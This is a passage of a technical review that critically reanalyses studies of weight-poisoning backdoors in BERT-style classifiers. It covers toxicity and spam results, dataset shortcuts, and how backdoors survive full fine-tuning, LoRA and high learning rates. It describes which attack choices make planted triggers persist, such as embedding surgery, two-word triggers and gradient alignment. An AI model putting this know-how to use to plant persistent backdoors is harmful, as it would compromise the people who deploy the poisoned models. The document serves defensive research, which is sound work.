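The unpoisoned model had a flip rate of 7.3% and a macro F1 of 80.2. When the attacker had the victim's data, all three attacks worked almost perfectly. With a proxy dataset instead, BadNet and RIPPLe lost between 13 and 25 points, while RIPPLES lost at most 3.3.

With Jigsaw as the proxy, RIPPLES flipped 232 tweets and RIPPLe 193, a gap too large to be due to which tweets were in the test set. The attacks differ only in embedding surgery, so this seems to have helped the triggers survive. The surgery used mostly polite words from Jigsaw, such as "thank", "please", "help" and "sorry", and mostly cheerful words from the Twitter proxy, such as "love", "great" and "happy". Both kinds of word are signs of inoffensive text on any platform, which may be why the surgery worked despite the domain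 shift.

All three attacks did 3 to 7 points better with tweets as the proxy than with Wikipedia comments. A proxy from the same platform may therefore be somewhat more useful to the attacker, though the gap for BadNet is within sampling error.

More clean training doesn't explain the lower toxicity results. Three passes through 13,240 tweets in batches of 32 take about 1,240 updates, while three passes through the usual release of SST-2 take about 6,300. The toxicity backdoors went through about a fifth as many updates, but BadNet and RIPPLe still did worse on toxicity under domain shift than they usually did on sentiment.

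Kurita and colleagues write that BadNet also does more harm to clean performance on toxicity, but the macro F1 scores contradict this. BadNet trained on Jigsaw scored 81.2, the highest of any model in the table and a point above the clean model. Differences of a point or two on 860 tweets are weak evidence in either direction.

#### How many offensive tweets pass without a trigger

The clean model's flip rate of 7.3% looks too low for a classifier with a macro F1 of 80.2. If it also missed only 7.3% of the 240 offensive tweets without triggers, it would have to flag about 137 of the 620 inoffensive ones (22%) to score 80.2. Zampieri and colleagues trained an older kind of network on the same data and also reached a macro F1 of 80, but their network flagged only 7% of inoffensive tweets and missed 37% of offensive ones.

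The clean BERT model may have leaned that heavily towards "offensive", or the inserted nonsense words may have pushed it that way. The 7.3% may also come from a different set of tweets. Which explanation is correct matters most for the middling results. If a poisoned classifier already let through a third of offensive tweets without a trigger, BadNet's 74.2% from Jigsaw would mean a gain of about 40 points, not 67, though the results near 100% would still show a strong backdoor.

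#### Keywords and label errors

Most tweets are inoffensive, so Zampieri and colleagues searched for words and phrases that often accompany offence. Half their tweets came from political searches, including "MAGA", "antifa", "conservatives" and "liberals". *SOLID* (2020), which describes a larger successor dataset, reports searching instead for common words with no particular link to offence.

Only 23.2% of the tweets found by searching for "conservatives" and 26.7% of those found by searching for "antifa" were offensive, compared with 33% overall. A classifier can therefore gain a little accuracy by treating both words as signs of inoffensive text, although they have no such meaning outside this dataset. Kurita and colleagues' list of words typical of inoffensive OffensEval tweets includes "conservatives" and the fragment "##fa", which is probably the end of "antifa" as BERT splits it. This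 artefact probably had little effect on the flip rates, because the rest of the list is mostly ordinary friendly vocabulary ("best", "thank", "beautiful"), and RIPPLES did as well or nearly as well with proxies whose lists lacked the political terms.

Label errors are harder to assess. Two people labelled each OffensEval tweet, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed about 60% of the time, but Zampieri and colleagues counted agreement only when both gave the same answers on whether the tweet was offensive, what type of offence it was and whom it targeted. In a trial, five annotators agreed well on whether tweets were offensive, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the trial covered only 21 tweets, too few to estimate an error rate for all 14,100.

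Reported rates of wrong labels in other datasets vary widely. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that usually under 10% of labels are wrong in well-known expert-labelled benchmarks. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports 28 errors in 120 sentiment posts and an error rate of 48.7% in a hate-speech dataset, which it attributes partly to vague category definitions. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) lists 420 wrong labels among 8,544 SST sentences (4.9%), but researchers corrupted those labels at random to test methods of finding mistakes, so the figure does not estimate the natural error rate.

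Wrong labels would mainly affect the baseline. If some tweets labelled "offensive" are really harmless, a good classifier will put them in the target class and the test will count them as flipped. This happens with both clean and poisoned models, so it cannot explain a rise from 7% to 100%. It could account for a few points of the difference between one attack at 74% and another at 80%.

### Spam

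The full Enron dataset is about half spam, but the proportion varies across its six parts. *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (2020) used the first two parts and kept only emails of 10 to 100 words, which left a dataset of 72% legitimate mail.

The attacker's only proxy is Ling-Spam, which is much smaller and less balanced. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, a 2025 study that fine-tuned BERT on both collections, reports that only 468 of Ling-Spam's 2,827 emails are spam. Taking legitimate mail from a mailing list goes back to *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which describes an early benchmark that mixed spam with messages from a moderated and therefore spam-free list.

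These are the flip rates in percent, again with macro F1 in brackets:

| Attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 97.1 (41.0) | 0.4 (98.8) | 57.8 (98.8) |
| Ling-Spam | 97.3 (41.0) | 24.5 (68.1) | 60.5 (68.8) |

The unpoisoned spam filter had a flip rate of 0.4% and a macro F1 of 99.0. BadNet's high flip rates came from filters that classified too poorly to be usable. Even with the victim's own dataset, RIPPLe was no more effective than having no backdoor.

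That leaves RIPPLES with full data knowledge as the one clear success. Its filter made so few errors on ordinary mail that, if the two classes are equal in size, it missed at most about 2.4% of untriggered spam. It let through 57.8% of spam with triggers, so the triggers account for at least 55 points. Getting more than half of their spam through is useful to an attacker, but this rate is far below the 100% on film reviews.

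#### The domain-shift results

The triggers may have contributed little to RIPPLES's score from Ling-Spam (60.5%), which would otherwise be surprising because it is slightly higher than the score from Enron itself (57.8%). If the classes were equal in size and all the filter's errors were on spam, its macro F1 of 68.8 would mean that it let through about 57% of spam with no trigger in it. The triggers would then have added only three or four points.

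The errors may instead have been mostly on legitimate mail, in which case the backdoor accounts for most of the 60.5%. Kurita and colleagues don't report how much untriggered spam these filters passed, so neither that figure nor RIPPLe's 24.5% establishes that a backdoor survived.

The low macro F1 is puzzling. The victim trained these filters on Enron, and the same training gave clean BERT weights a score of 99.0. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, BERT models trained on Ling-Spam but not Enron classified 70% to 72% of Enron emails correctly, which works out to a macro F1 of about 70 to 72. Kurita and colleagues' filters scored slightly lower after three passes through the Enron data.

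The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies prepared the emails differently, but it could also mean that the victim's training failed in these runs. If so, the flip rates were measured on a model still close to the one the attacker released, and they are weak evidence about whether the backdoor can survive successful fine-tuning. Training on Enron was sensitive to the learning rate, and the researchers found that any rate above 2e-5 made the error grow. A victim would probably discard a filter whose training had failed.

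#### Settings chosen with the victim's data

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty in RIPPLe and RIPPLES. For sentiment and toxicity, Kurita and colleagues used 0.1, the value they had chosen on IMDb. The model failed to learn the spam backdoor at that value, so they searched for a better one on held-out Enron emails and chose 0.00001.

This is harmless in the full-data setting, where the attacker is assumed to have the Enron data. In the domain-shift setting, the attacker is supposed to have only Ling-Spam, but Kurita and colleagues used information from the victim's dataset to configure part of the attack. The Ling-Spam results are therefore probably better than a real attacker with only Ling-Spam would get.

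How much better is unclear. An attacker without any Enron emails would notice during poisoning that the backdoor wasn't forming and could lower λ, but could not check which lower value gave the best results after the victim's training. The sentiment results with a Yelp or Amazon proxy and the toxicity results with either proxy don't have this problem, because their settings came from IMDb.

The tiny λ also makes RIPPLe's result harder to interpret. With such a weak penalty, RIPPLe's training objective may have been close to BadNet's, yet BadNet broke the filter and RIPPLe left it fully working, without a backdoor. The number of poisoning updates could explain part of the difference, and instability between single runs could also explain it. The published results don't separate these two explanations.

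### Why spam was harder

Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attack works less well on spam because spam emails contain strong signals of their own, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes and drugs. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it, though they could have checked whether the emails whose classification did not flip were the most blatant ones.

The clean filter's behaviour fits the conjecture. It passed only 0.4% of spam even after the researchers had put thirty nonsense words into each item, so it must have classified the spam with high confidence from the remaining text.

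The other two tasks suggest that strong signals are not enough to stop a backdoor. The flip rate on SST-2 was 100%, so a single trigger flipped even the bluntest negative sentence in the set. Offensive tweets often contain obvious cues as well, and *Tool and Infrastructure for Offensive Language Error Analysis (OLEA) in English* (2022) notes that classifiers catch explicit keywords well but are poor at recognising implied offence. RIPPLES still flipped every offensive tweet when it had the victim's data. The conjecture could still hold for long texts, because a 300-word email may contain dozens of cues, compared with one or two in a tweet.

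#### The filter may recognise where an email came from

A filter can do well on the Enron dataset by recognising Enron's internal correspondence, without learning much about what makes a message spam, such as mentions of drugs or easy money. The legitimate mail comes from the mailboxes of six Enron employees, which *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) lists as farmer-d, kaminski-v, kitchen-l, williams-w3, beck-s and lokay-m. Much of the spam came from elsewhere, including the SpamAssassin collection and the Honeypot project, according to the *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025).

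The words that Kurita and colleagues found most typical of legitimate mail suggest this. Besides "vince", they include "enron" (which BERT splits into two fragments), "louise" and "2001". Vince Kaminski and Louise Kitchen owned two of the six mailboxes. The year also hints at the source, since Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, while *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the 2006 paper behind the dataset, describes its spam as fresh.

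The 2025 study of BERT filters found similar words by a different method. It looked for words that appear only in legitimate Enron mail and strongly influence a simpler classifier. Its list includes "kaminski", "lokay" and "enrononline", the name of the company's trading website. When the researchers added such words to spam, unpoisoned BERT filters let much more of it through, but only if the words came early in the email. The position probably mattered so much because the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. They still classified 98.9% of Enron emails correctly, so the subject line and the first sentence or so are nearly always enough to tell spam from legitimate mail.

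Researchers have long known about this kind of clue. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues warn in *SPAM E-mail Database* that the word "george" and the area code "650" indicate legitimate mail in their collection, because the legitimate mail came from their workplace and personal correspondence. They advise anyone building a general filter to hide such clues or gather legitimate mail from a much wider range of people.

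A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score highly when its training and test data come from the same dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, explains that the shortcut is then equally present in both parts, and recommends testing on a different dataset. BERT spam filters do badly on this test. One trained on Ling-Spam classified 99.7% of Ling-Spam correctly but only 70.4% of Enron, where it blocked 40% of the legitimate mail.

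Poor transfer between two collections doesn't prove that the filter relied on source clues, since linguists and energy traders also write about different things. The most recent evidence is also mixed. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) pooled six email collections, including Enron and Ling-Spam, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies classified 98.5% of the emails correctly. The researchers then built a second kind of classifier from categories of words, such as urgency, greed and technical discussion. Technical discussion appeared almost only in legitimate mail, and they suspected that it and two other categories reflected a message's source rather than its intent.

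To check whether the three suspect categories were the main source of the problem, Hamid and colleagues trained these category-based classifiers on five collections and tested them on the sixth. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious email above a random legitimate one (0.5 is chance). Removing the three categories raised the score from 0.62 to 0.70 when Enron was the unseen collection, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.62 when CEAS_08 was. The average stayed at 0.71. They conclude that the three categories may not have been the main source of the problem. They did not run this test on the classifier that scored 98.5%.

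Spammers also send the same message many times with small changes, so near-copies of a training email can end up in the test set. A filter will recognise these more easily than emails from a new campaign, which would make the backdoor look weaker in testing than in real use. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) guards against this by keeping similar emails in the same part when it splits the Enron data.

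#### What source clues mean for the backdoor

Source recognition may explain the gap between RIPPLe's 0.4% and the 57.8% that RIPPLES reached with the same data. The words that embedding surgery averaged in this dataset were mostly Enron names, so the filter would treat thirty triggers in a spam email somewhat like thirty mentions of Enron, Vince and Louise. Clean training on Enron would strengthen the link between those names and "not spam", which might also make the triggers more effective.

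This account explains the Ling-Spam list less well. Apart from "language" and "linguistics", the list consists of punctuation marks and common words like "of" and "the", which an Enron filter is unlikely to treat as signs of legitimate mail. Triggers built from them should work worse, but the reported flip rate was slightly higher, at 60.5%. That would make sense if most of the flipped messages were spam that the damaged filter would have let through even without the triggers.

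Both explanations for why spam filters are hard to poison could be true, since drug advertisements and missing Enron names would each make the clean filter confident. But they lead to different predictions for real filters. If the content of spam protects the filter, a company's filter should resist poisoning about as well as the one in the experiment. If the protection comes from how researchers assembled the data, it may not exist at a company whose spam and legitimate mail arrive in the same mailboxes and mention the same people. The attack could then be easier, but it could also be harder, because embedding surgery would have fewer reliable words to imitate.

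The spam dataset from TREC 2006 could help settle the question. TREC is a series of public evaluations of search and filtering systems, and for the 2006 round the organisers altered the spam to match the recipients, mail servers and dates of the legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) covers the procedure. Repeating the weight-poisoning test on mail prepared this way would show whether spam still resists the backdoor once the easiest clues to its source are gone.

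## What happens when the victim fine-tunes differently

The near-perfect flip rates on film reviews come from a single training recipe, with a learning rate of 2e-5, 32 texts per update and the Adam optimiser. Victims choose their own settings, so an attacker can't count on that recipe. Kurita and colleagues took RIPPLES, their strongest attack, gave it full knowledge of SST-2, and changed the victim's settings one at a time:

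| Victim's change | Updates (approx.) | Label flip rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of 1e-5 | 6,300 | 100 | 91.3 |
| SGD instead of Adam | 6,300 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batch size 8 | 25,000 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate 5e-5 | 6,300 | 65.0 | 90.1 |

Only the learning rate made a clear difference. Kurita and colleagues write that the smaller batch also weakened the backdoor, but 99.7% is about one sentence short of 100%.

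The weight decay and SGD experiments are weak tests. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, and 1e-5 is a thousandth of the 0.01 that *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) uses for similar models. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam rescales the steps so that their size depends mostly on the learning rate. A rate of 2e-5 is therefore very low for SGD. If the researchers kept that rate, the weights may hardly have moved, which would explain why the backdoor survived.

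### A higher rate and a smaller batch together

Kurita and colleagues then repeated the sentiment and toxicity tests on BERT with both a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. These are the flip rates in percent, with accuracy (SST-2) or macro F1 (OffensEval) on clean texts in brackets:

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 39.5 (89.5) | 50.5 (90.2) | 63.1 (90.7) |
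| SST-2 | IMDb | 10.3 (76.6) | 29.6 (89.8) | 52.8 (90.1) |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 25.5 (87.0) | 14.3 (91.3) | 50.0 (91.4) |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 14.7 (82.3) | 10.3 (90.4) | 55.8 (91.6) |
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 56.7 (78.3) | 64.2 (78.9) | 100 (78.7) |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 57.1 (79.9) | 65.0 (79.6) | 81.7 (79.2) |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 49.6 (79.6) | 66.7 (80.4) | 91.3 (79.3) |

The unpoisoned models had flip rates of 6.3% on SST-2 and 13.9% on OffensEval, with clean scores of 90.9 and 79.3.

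On SST-2, the scores of 100% at the default settings hid large differences between attacks. With those settings, RIPPLe flipped every negative sentence when the attacker had Yelp or Amazon reviews. When the victim fine-tuned differently, it flipped 14.3% with Yelp and 10.3% with Amazon, not far above the clean model. A perfect flip rate therefore doesn't show how close a backdoor is to failing. BadNet's results with a proxy dataset are even weaker evidence, because its classifiers made so many ordinary errors.

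When the attacker used SST-2, RIPPLES scored 63.1%, compared with 65.0% when only the learning rate rose. That difference is within sampling error, so the smaller batch again seems to have had little effect.

The toxicity backdoors survived better, especially the RIPPLES ones. OffensEval is a smaller dataset, so its victim makes about 5,000 updates at these settings, compared with 25,000 on SST-2. Each tweet also contains three triggers instead of one. Either could explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

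Kurita and colleagues state that RIPPLES keeps a flip rate of at least 50% in all cases, but this is true only of the BERT results above, not of XLNet, the other model they tested. In their appendix, RIPPLES flipped between 28.3% and 40.2% of negative sentences on XLNet at the higher learning rate and smaller batch size. BadNet with full data knowledge flipped 13.6%, against 12.9% for the clean model, so no measurable backdoor remained. RIPPLe did no better, with rates from 10.5% to 15.1%.

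XLNet also trained poorly at these settings. The clean model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%, and all twelve poisoned models scored higher than that. There is no obvious reason why poisoning would improve accuracy on ordinary reviews, so chance differences between runs were probably large.

The backdoor might have weakened because the victim's learning rate differed from the attacker's, not because it was high. To check, Kurita and colleagues also used RIPPLES to plant the backdoor at the victim's rate of 5e-5. The IMDb run diverged. In the other runs, the flip rates were 60.2% with SST-2, 53.1% with Yelp and 56.7% with Amazon, all within about three points of the earlier results. Matching the victim's rate therefore barely helped the attacker, and it lowered clean accuracy to between 88.5% and 88.7%.

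### Layerwise poisoning at higher rates

Li and colleagues designed layerwise weight poisoning (LWP) to survive such changes. They fine-tuned sentiment classifiers at 1e-4, twice the top of what they call the normal range for BERT (2e-5 to 5e-5), and spam filters at 5e-5. All the flip rates are in percent:

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | LWP | LWP(CT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
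| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |

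On SST-2, BadNet's flip rate of 12.0% is within sampling error of the clean model's 8.9%, while LWP still flipped more than half the texts. LWP's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps might be. Of the 16 flip rates for poisoned sentiment classifiers, 13 are multiples of half a point, compared with about three expected by chance. Li and colleagues may therefore have tested on samples of 200 texts, which would give each figure a margin of error of up to seven points.

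The persistent backdoors also lowered performance on SST-2. The clean model scored 92.5%, LWP 89.5%, and LWP(CT), the version with a two-word trigger, 87.5%. Kurita and colleagues rejected attack settings that lowered performance by more than two points, so both would be too damaging by that standard.

#### Differences from the 2020 tests

BadNet's drop from 100% in 2020 to 12.0% here can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, because other parts of the setup changed too. Li and colleagues made "negative" the target class instead of "positive", planted the backdoor with five passes through the data instead of a fixed number of updates, and used a slightly different list of trigger words. They also inserted one trigger in every text, regardless of length. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues also used one on SST-2, but they used thirty in the spam test.

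Better evidence on the learning rate comes from Li and colleagues, who varied it within their own setup in a series of runs on SST-2. At 2e-5 every attack worked. The backdoors began to fade at 5e-5, and by 7e-5 BadNet and RIPPLe had dropped below 50%. LWP declined more slowly. They say it keeps its effect until the rate is too high for training to converge, but this overstates its persistence, since it had lost over 40% of its flips at 1e-4.

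#### Spam at 5e-5

The Enron results conflict with the 2020 results, in which training failed at any learning rate above 2e-5. Li and colleagues trained their filters at 5e-5, and every filter reached an F1 of at least 98.2. RIPPLe flipped 20.4% of the Enron spam with a single trigger, whereas in 2020 it flipped 0.4% with thirty triggers and a lower learning rate. Using fewer triggers and a higher learning rate should have weakened the attack, so some other difference in setup evidently mattered more, perhaps how thoroughly the attacker planted the backdoor.

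With Ling-Spam as the proxy, BadNet, RIPPLe and LWP all flipped less than 3% of Enron spam. In 2020, RIPPLe and RIPPLES had flipped much more of it, but their filters were badly damaged. The new filters worked, which strengthens the suspicion that much of the earlier flipping was ordinary misclassification. However, Li and colleagues left out embedding surgery and used fewer triggers, so this isn't a clean replication.

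LWP(CT) did much better on Enron than plain LWP. Li and colleagues suggest that a two-word trigger forces the model to learn a connection between the words that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase. They didn't test this explanation, or the simpler possibility that two rare words are a stronger signal than one.

#### More triggers in longer texts

IMDb reviews average about 230 words, so one trigger is a small part of the text. Li and colleagues repeated the weakest IMDb test, in which the attacker had only SST-2, with more triggers. LWP's flip rate rose from 15.0% with one trigger to 40.4% with five and 55.7% with ten. BadNet's rose from 11.0% to 26.7% and 37.0%, while RIPPLe's rose only from 11.5% to 14.5% and 17.5%.

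Fine-tuning had therefore left more of the LWP and BadNet backdoors in place than the one-trigger test suggested. How much more is uncertain, because Li and colleagues don't report how often ten triggers mislead a clean model. BadNet and RIPPLe were level with one trigger, but BadNet was far ahead with ten.

### A first-order account of forgetting

Kurita and colleagues based RIPPLe on a short calculation of what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let θ be the released weights and η the learning rate. L_P is the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered texts receive the target class, and L_FT is the loss on the victim's clean task. A gradient, written ∇, points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so the victim's step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_FT. The backdoor loss then changes by

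L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) = −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT) + terms of order η²

The inner product ∇L_P · ∇L_FT is the sum of the two gradients' weight-by-weight products. It is positive when lowering either loss moves the weights mostly the same way. Clean training then also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor without the victim knowing. If it is negative, the clean training step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe's penalty, λ × max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT), is zero unless the inner product is negative.

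A higher learning rate should damage the layers above the trigger's embedding but leave the embedding alone, because the embedding's gradient on clean data is close to zero. Results from Kurita and colleagues fit this prediction. Embedding surgery without RIPPLe left flip rates of 30.1% to 38.6% on SST-2 after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-5 with a batch size of 8. With Yelp or Amazon as the proxy, these rates were at least twice those of RIPPLe without surgery.

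The full RIPPLES attack scored 50.0% to 63.1%. Doing the embedding surgery after RIPPLe instead of before it lowered the rate to between 25.7% and 38.0%. Surgery followed by BadNet scored 29.0% to 57.2%, slightly beating RIPPLES with Amazon reviews. The changed embedding thus seems to help most when the attacker then trains the other layers to respond to it.

The account also suggests that a strongly planted backdoor should last longer. When the model already gives the target class a probability near 1, the backdoor gradient is tiny, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. Zhan and colleagues derived a similar result for coding agents and tested it by varying either the backdoor's initial strength or its gradient compatibility while holding the other roughly fixed. Higher values of each were associated with a higher success rate after clean fine-tuning. When they trained a released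 model with 7 billion weights to increase both, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%.

#### Where the account stops holding

The calculation covers one small step, but the victim takes thousands. If the inner product stayed the same throughout, the damage would grow with the learning rate times the number of updates. Cutting the batch size to 8 quadruples the number of updates, while raising the learning rate to 5e-5 multiplies each step by 2.5. The smaller batch size should then have harmed RIPPLES more, but it left the flip rate at 99.7%, while the higher learning rate cut it to 65.0%. The size of each step must matter in a way that the first-order term doesn't capture.

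The terms of order η² are one candidate, since they grow faster than the step. Cui and colleagues include such a term in an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

Here Δ limits how far the weights move in total, G limits the size of the gradients, β describes how sharply the loss can bend, υ is a positive constant and cos φ is the cosine of the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients. The bound rules out a rise in the loss only while Δ is below 2υG cos φ/β. The better aligned the gradients are, the further the victim can move the weights within this limit, but a large enough change can exceed it at any alignment. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, derives a similar bound from the gradient angle and a curvature constant. That bound also holds only in a small region around the released weights.

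Cui and colleagues' own measurements show that a backdoor can weaken even when the inner product is positive. For BadNet on SST-2, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.20, and the success rate still fell from 100% to 70%. They call this a misalignment that makes clean training conflict with the backdoor, but a cosine of 0.20 means the gradients weakly agree, and under the first-order account, the backdoor should have become slightly stronger. With a trigger chosen to raise the cosine to 0.60, the success rate stayed at 100%. They computed these gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representations of the text, not its weights, so the cosine is only a proxy for the quantity in the formula. The cosine may also change during training.

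Adam causes a further mismatch because it rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients, so the victim's weights don't move exactly along −∇L_FT. The formula also describes loss, but the experiments measure flipped labels. A backdoor that gives "positive" a probability of 99.9% can lose much of its strength before any prediction changes. Flip rates can therefore stay near 100% over a range of learning rates and then drop quickly.

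### Training only a small part of the model

Many users of large models don't update all the weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small number of new ones. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds to a frozen weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With the thin side of B and A set to 8, a typical choice, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers in its place, or 1.6%. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning instead train a few artificial "words", lists of numbers that the model reads along with the text.

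Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared these methods with full fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates in percent for a victim who fine-tunes on SST-2, when the attacker has planted a BadNet backdoor with the trigger "mn":

| Model | Attacker's data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
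|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SST-2 | 45.80 | 98.35 | 95.63 | 98.24 | 96.37 |
| BERT-large | IMDb | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | 44.73 | 100 | 93.21 | 91.97 | 76.38 |
| RoBERTa-large | IMDb | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| LLaMA-7B | SST-2 | 35.97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | IMDb | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in every row. An intuitive reason is that the poisoned weights all remain, and the small set of added weights is trained on data without the trigger. *Obliviate* (2024) shows the same contrast for a different attack on RoBERTa. After parameter-efficient tuning, the model's output for triggered text stayed close to the attacker's chosen pattern, while full fine-tuning moved it far enough away for the model to give the right label.

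The results for full fine-tuning are much less regular, and they don't show that it reliably removes backdoors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a backdoor survives better when the attacker has the victim's own data, but for BERT in this table it survived better with proxy data (77.63% against 45.80%). On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the same trigger kept a success rate of at least 99.6% after full fine-tuning in all three models. On CR, a set of product reviews, it kept at least 99.58% in LLaMA.

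Several details make these figures hard to compare with the 2020 ones. Zhao and colleagues poisoned only 800 to 1,500 texts and changed no labels, adding the trigger only to texts already in the target class. This may have produced a more fragile backdoor than the 2020 method, which poisoned half the training texts. Zhao and colleagues also used learning rates from 2e-5 to 2e-3 depending on the fine-tuning method, so the columns differ in more than the number of trained weights. They report no success rates for clean models. This hardly matters when the backdoor's success rate is 99%, but a few of RoBERTa's 13.75 points are probably ordinary errors.

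#### Newer adapters

Luong and Chen argue that the small number of trained weights isn't the main reason LoRA fails to forget. In their account, the added matrix is too weak compared with the frozen one, and it points in the wrong directions. For a simplified linear classifier, they derive a threshold for the scaling factor above which the correct label wins on triggered text:

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

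The σ terms are the largest singular values of the frozen and added matrices, which are the most that each matrix can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the backdoor's strength within the frozen weights, and ρ_eff is how reliably the added matrix favours the correct label even when the trigger is present. The stated assumption makes ρ_bd a lower limit on the backdoor's strength, but the proof needs an upper limit. The result follows once this is corrected.

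An experiment by Luong and Chen on LLaMA supports the general idea. They trained an ordinary LoRA addition on SST-2 and multiplied it by increasing factors. The success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate factors, then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell.

They also fine-tuned poisoned BERT-large models with three newer variants of LoRA: PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA. With "mn" as the trigger and IMDb as the attacker's data, the attack's success rates on SST-2 were 42.57%, 56.11% and 35.09%, all lower than the 77.63% for full fine-tuning, even though the three methods train only a small fraction of the weights. However, when the trigger was a whole sentence ("I watched this 3D movie"), the success rate stayed at 99.9% or higher with all three. On LLaMA, none of them brought the success rate below 91.9%, even with "mn" as the trigger.

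These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Luong and Chen copied their figures for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, but report the best of several attempts for their own runs. They also used the variants' default settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that LoRA variants perform similarly once each one's learning rate is well chosen, and that many studies never tune it. That finding concerns accuracy on mathematical problems, but it raises the possibility that PiSSA and OLoRA forgot more because their defaults produced larger updates.

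They also suggest that LoRA makes only small changes because the poisoned model can already do the task, which fits BERT better than LLaMA. After poisoning on IMDb, BERT classified 75.84% of SST-2 correctly without fine-tuning. LLaMA classified 51.13% correctly, barely better than guessing, so its adapter had to learn nearly all of the task, yet the backdoor still survived at 100%.

### How victims choose a rate and a checkpoint

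The experiments fix the learning rate, but a careful victim would try several and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out clean data. In the 2020 tests on SST-2, that victim would have picked 2e-5 over 5e-5, because the poisoned classifier scored 92.3% at the lower rate and 90.1% at the higher. That choice would have left the flip rate at 100%.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports such a search for a classifier that decides whether prompts are safe. Accuracy peaked at a learning rate of 5e-6 for full fine-tuning and 5e-5 for LoRA, each a quarter of the rate originally planned. The experiment didn't involve a backdoor, but it shows that ordinary tuning can lead a victim to even gentler settings than those under which BERT's backdoors survived.

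Checkpoint selection could also help a backdoor survive. Victims often save the model several times during training and deploy the version with the best validation score. If that is an early version, it has had less clean training and probably keeps more of the backdoor. Li and colleagues always tested the final model, so their results don't show how large this effect is. Zhan and colleagues saw the backdoor's success rate fluctuate during the clean fine-tuning of their coding agents, so the result can also depend on when the tester stops training.

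Luong and Chen pick the best of several runs, which distorts the measurement more directly. When the aim is to show that a method removes backdoors, the "best" run may be the one with the lowest attack success rate. A victim cannot choose a run this way, because measuring that rate requires knowing the trigger.

### A high learning rate as a defence

Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training diverges can be an effective countermeasure. It requires no knowledge of the trigger and no extra software, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. For clean BERT on SST-2, the higher rate and smaller batch lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%, or about 17 more errors in 872 sentences. For XLNet, accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Li and colleagues' clean BERT still scored 92.5% at a rate of 1e-4 with the usual batch of 32, so a high rate need not reduce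 accuracy much.

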